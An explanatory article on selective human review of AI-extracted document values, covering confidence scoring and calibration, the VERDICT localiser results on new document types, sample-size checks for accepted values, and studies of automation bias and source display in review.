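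In selective review, the system gives each value a confidence score. The organisation sets a threshold, accepts every value that scores above it, and sends the rest to people. Coverage is the share of values accepted, and precision is the share of accepted values that are right.

Suppose a system extracts 10,000 values, of which 1,000 are wrong. At the chosen threshold it accepts 7,000 with a precision of 98 percent, and reviewers catch and correct 80 percent of the errors they receive:

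| | Values | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 7,000 | 140 | 140 |
| Sent to reviewers | 3,000 | 860 | 172 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 312 |

If the same reviewers checked all 10,000 values, 200 errors would remain. Selective review leaves 112 more errors but requires 7,000 fewer checks. If the reviewers instead checked 3,000 values chosen at random, they would see only about 300 of the errors, and 760 would remain. The benefit comes almost entirely from the score, which concentrates the errors in the review queue.

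Reviewers never see the accepted values, so better reviewers can't reduce the total below 140. Raising the threshold can reduce it further, but it sends more values to review.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often values with that score are right, for example if about 90 percent of the values scored 0.9 are right. Without calibration, an organisation can't tell from a threshold how many errors it will let through.

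Calibration alone isn't enough to tell right values from wrong ones. In the example, a system that gave every value a score of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which values were wrong. The usual measure of how well scores separate the two is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

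Many obvious confidence scores are poor at ranking values by how likely they are to be wrong. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested three such scores on invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, about 27 percent of which were wrong. The AUROC was 0.705 for the model's token probabilities, 0.692 for the confidence it stated when asked, and 0.744 for agreement across five extractions of each field. At a threshold of 0.5, all three methods accepted almost every value.

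According to Kumar, many errors begin on the page. A model can misread a blurred digit and still give the wrong digit a high probability. Kumar therefore combined 40 signals, including the OCR software's confidence score, image sharpness, and whether a second, differently worded extraction gave the same value. This raised the AUROC to 0.928. The combined scores still differed from observed accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, but recalibrating them on labelled examples reduced the gap to 3. The test set had only 267 fields, so the exact figures are uncertain.

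Simple arithmetic can expose some exaggerated claims about selective review. If 73 percent of a system's values are right and a score is used to select 80 percent of them for acceptance, precision can be at most 73 ÷ 80, or about 91 percent, even if every right value is accepted. Kumar's figure for precision at 80 percent coverage is above this limit, so it must be a mistake.

### Separate scores for the value and its location

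Kumar's system scores only the value. Harikrishnan and colleagues built VERDICT to give the value and its location separate scores, since either can be right when the other is wrong. VERDICT works alongside an existing extractor without changing it:

1. The extractor, in this case Gemini 3 Flash, returns a value for each field.
2. A small localiser, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and all the values, and returns a box for each value it can find.
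3. A program collects signals from the localiser, including the probabilities of the coordinates it wrote and its internal states while writing them. The program also runs OCR on the page to check whether the words in the box match the value, and counts how often the value appears in the document.
4. A small neural network turns these signals into two probabilities, one that the value is right and one that the box is right.

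The researchers trained the localiser on 10,500 invoices and other business documents. They then tested it on similar documents and on two types it had not seen, shareholding notices and registrations of foreign agents. A box counted as right if its IoU with the correct box was at least 0.4. The table shows the share of fields located correctly, with a plain search of the OCR text for comparison:

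| Documents | Localiser before training | Localiser after training | OCR search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training documents | 42.1% | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| Shareholding notices | 1.9% | 58.6% | 68.6% |
| Foreign agent registrations | 42.1% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

Training helped everywhere, but the search still did better on the shareholding notices, which print their values exactly as the extractor returns them.

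The localiser's internal states, which are available only because its weights are public, helped greatly on familiar types of document. For the untrained localiser, adding them and the visual features of the marked region raised the AUROC from 0.730 to 0.914 for values and from 0.681 to 0.906 for locations. The gains were smaller but still clear after training, when using all the signals gave an AUROC of 0.940 for values and 0.867 for locations.

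Values were harder to score when a schema contained several fields of the same kind, such as two dates. The AUROC for these values was 0.050 to 0.133 lower than for other fields. Reviewers may therefore need to check an invoice date and a due date more often than their scores suggest.

### What happens on new document types

With all signals, the trained system's AUROC for values fell to 0.611 on the shareholding notices and 0.783 on the registrations. For locations it fell to 0.636 and 0.739. The internal states now made location judgments worse, and a version that used only the coordinate probabilities and the OCR check scored higher, at 0.778 and 0.765.

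The thresholds stopped working too. Each cell below gives the share of accepted items that were right, followed by coverage:

| Documents | Location score of at least 0.50 | Location score of at least 0.90 | Value score of at least 0.50 | Value score of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training documents | 89.8% of 92% | 95.9% of 67% | 88.4% of 62% | 94.5% of 45% |
| Shareholding notices | 68.4% of 77% | 66.8% of 54% | 81.7% of 74% | 81.9% of 34% |
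| Foreign agent registrations | 84.2% of 58% | 74.5% of 23% | 95.4% of 49% | 97.7% of 16% |

A third of the boxes that scored at least 0.90 on the shareholding notices were wrong. Raising the threshold for locations on the registrations made the accepted boxes less accurate. A company that sets its threshold using invoices and then starts processing registrations could accept many wrong locations without the scores indicating a problem.

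A small number of labelled examples restored much of the performance that the location scores had lost. The AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905 with 117 labelled fields from ten shareholding notices, and from 0.675 to 0.829 with 124 fields from 50 registrations. The localiser needed no further training.

Recalibration was less reliable for values. On the notices, the AUROC for values rose from 0.605 to 0.799, but on the registrations it fell from 0.841 to 0.745, and it reached only 0.769 with 358 labelled fields. A likely reason is that about 86 percent of the registration values were right, so 124 fields would contain only about 17 errors to learn from. A company should set aside some labelled documents to check that recalibration improves both scores before it uses the recalibrated scores.

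### A good ranking score with almost nothing accepted

One of the least useful versions of the system in the VERDICT tests had an AUROC of 0.980, among the highest. Its localiser had not yet been trained and placed only 117 of 6,229 boxes correctly on the shareholding notices. The system rightly gave nearly all the boxes low scores, and the few correct ones usually scored higher than the rest. Its calibration was also excellent, with an average gap of less than one percentage point between scores and actual accuracy.

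But at a threshold of 0.50 this version accepted about 1 percent of the locations, and only 64 percent of those were right. At 0.80 it accepted almost none. A buyer who saw only the AUROC and the calibration figure would choose it over the trained localiser, which had an AUROC of 0.636 but located 58.6 percent of the fields. Harikrishnan and colleagues therefore report precision and coverage at the same threshold. Buyers should ask vendors for both figures, measured on the buyers' own documents.

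### Sampling the accepted values

The accepted values need a check of their own, because nobody has looked at them. Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 1 percent are wrong. If exactly 1 percent were wrong, the chance that a random sample of n values would contain no errors is:

0.99ⁿ

If 1 percent of the accepted values were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 299 would be just under 5 percent. If a person checks 299 randomly chosen values and finds no errors, the company can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the accepted values are wrong. The required sample size is almost the same for 7,000 values as for 7 million. At 30 seconds per value, the check takes about two and a half hours.

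In the example, 2 percent of the accepted values are wrong, so a sample of 299 would contain about six errors on average and almost always at least one. A good set of values can also fail the check. If only 0.5 percent were wrong, the sample would be free of errors just 22 percent of the time. A company that wants to allow for one error has to plan a sample of 473 from the start, since adding more values after a bad result would weaken the claim.

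The sample has to consist of individual values drawn from across all the documents. Checking every field on eight invoices with 40 fields each would supply 320 values, but one bad scan could account for most of the errors, or the sample could miss the bad scans altogether. The sample should also include fields that the system left blank with high confidence. The company needs a new sample whenever the extraction model changes.

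The calculation assumes that the person checking the sample catches every error. To support the same claim, someone who catches only 80 percent would need to check 373 values and find no errors. A safer method is to hide the system's value, have the person type what the page shows, and let a program compare the two.

### Automation bias

Hiding the system's value from the clerk prevents automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contradictory information. In ordinary review, the clerk sees the value before reading the page and only has to click to approve it.

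Evidence of automation bias depends on who takes part in the studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

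In the largest experiment on a task close to document extraction, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value labelled as coming from an AI, although the researchers had chosen it. The workers had to decide whether the value was right.

How often they caught a wrong value depended on the type of error:

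- **Misread digits:** 82 percent.
- **A figure from the wrong year or emissions category:** about 77 percent.
- **A figure that broke the written rules for the task:** 31 percent.

One rule, for example, was that a value had to cover the whole company. The rules were on every screen, but applying them took more thought than comparing digits. An invoice clerk faces a similar problem when the schema requires "total due" to exclude credits, so the review screen should show the field's description as well as the box.

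People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. When participants had to type a correction for each value they rejected, they rejected fewer values, both right and wrong. The effect on overall accuracy was small, but most review screens create the same incentive to approve values, because approving a value takes one click and correcting it takes several.

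Beck and colleagues did not include a group that read the tables without a suggested value, so their experiment shows which errors people missed, but not how many they missed because of the suggestion.

### Does showing the source help?

In the most realistic study of cited sources, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues had 66 law students review real court files from debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. The files averaged about 55 pages, some of them scanned. Half of the students worked without AI. The others had an AI recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotes or tables they could view highlighted in the original PDF.

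Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9 percent less time per requirement. The gains were largest when students had to find a fact in many pages. Accuracy rose from 86 to 95 percent for finding the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off, but only from 90 to 91 percent for checking whether the judgment requested more than the original complaint.

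The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. The study can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The assistant alone was right about the written-off balance 94 percent of the time. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students took by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries brought no benefit.

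Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared different kinds of support directly. They asked 162 online participants to check fields that an AI had extracted from three news articles about wildlife research. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full PDF, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the last saw an AI explanation of the answer. The final two columns are calculated from the study's averages:

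| Support | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people missed far more errors in some conditions than in others. People who read explanations worked fastest and accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who saw passages caught the most errors but also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three passages didn't always contain enough evidence. In a payment system, rejecting a correct value usually wastes some time, but accepting a wrong one can lose money.

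Highlighting can also make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model marks the key facts in a question and in its own answer. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to short mathematics and reading problems were right. With highlights, they took 47 seconds instead of 62 and recognised 84 percent of the right answers instead of 79 percent. But they caught only 55 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent without highlights.

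By these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75 percent of the answers are right. Most extraction output is more accurate than that, but selective review deliberately sends reviewers a higher share of errors. In the earlier example, 71 percent of the values sent to reviewers are right, so highlights like these would let more errors through and slightly reduce the reviewers' overall accuracy.

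The catch rates in these studies give a rough idea of how much reviewers matter. The table applies them to the 860 errors in the example's review queue and adds the 140 errors that the system accepted without review:

| Study and condition | Errors caught | Errors left among 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, misread digits | 82% | 295 |
| Irons and colleagues, three passages | 81% | 303 |
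| *HoT*, no highlights | 72% | 381 |
| *HoT*, highlights | 55% | 527 |
| Irons and colleagues, AI explanation | 40% | 656 |
| Beck and colleagues, broken rules | 31% | 733 |

The 80 percent assumed in the example is close to the best result in these tests. None of the tests involved invoice review, so the results do not predict performance on that task.

### Sources that nobody opens

Showing sources helps only if reviewers look at them. Irons and colleagues excluded participants who rarely opened the supporting information, so their results describe people who made some effort to check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of AI chat systems hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every system studied, yet most were satisfied with the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier research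 in which checking sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer, although some still relied on wrong answers. It also cites evidence that people engage more with sources shown within the page than with links to other sites. A review screen should therefore show the marked passage beside the value without requiring a click.

More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that linked each claim in an AI answer to claims and evidence in scientific papers. The participants trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but relied on it just as much when editing its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the effort of checking explain why lower trust didn't reduce reliance.

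### AI with review compared with people alone

Some studies compare the whole process with manual work instead of examining the source display. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* followed six medical reviews, in which staff took 9,341 data items from 63 published studies. When Claude models extracted the data and a person verified it, 9.0 percent of the items were wrong, compared with 11.0 percent when people did all the work. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5 percent with AI and 2.7 percent without it. The AI process saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most frequent error in both processes.

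*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports similar results from a smaller pilot. Two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial publications with an accuracy of 0.85 when they could see a model's output and 0.80 when they couldn't, and they worked 26.9 percent faster with the output. Such results support using AI with human review, but they don't show how much the reviewer and the model each contributed.

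### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests what a bounding box adds when trained staff check values from invoices, payslips or contracts. Zhang and colleagues argue that boxes let reviewers identify and correct errors quickly, but ExtractBench measures the accuracy of the boxes, not of the reviewers. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the usefulness of source passages for answers drawn from documents at 4.75 out of 5, but people can find a passage useful and still overlook an error in it.

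These experiments also don't test how carefully people check when errors are rare. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and half were wrong in the *HoT* study. A clerk who sees one error in a hundred values may check less carefully than the participants did.

An organisation with a review queue could fill both gaps during its normal work. The software would hide the box for a random half of the values and plant known errors in both halves, including misread digits, figures from the wrong column and broken rules. It would record how long reviewers took and which planted errors they caught. It would remove any they missed before the values reached the accounts. About 300 planted errors in each half would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent.
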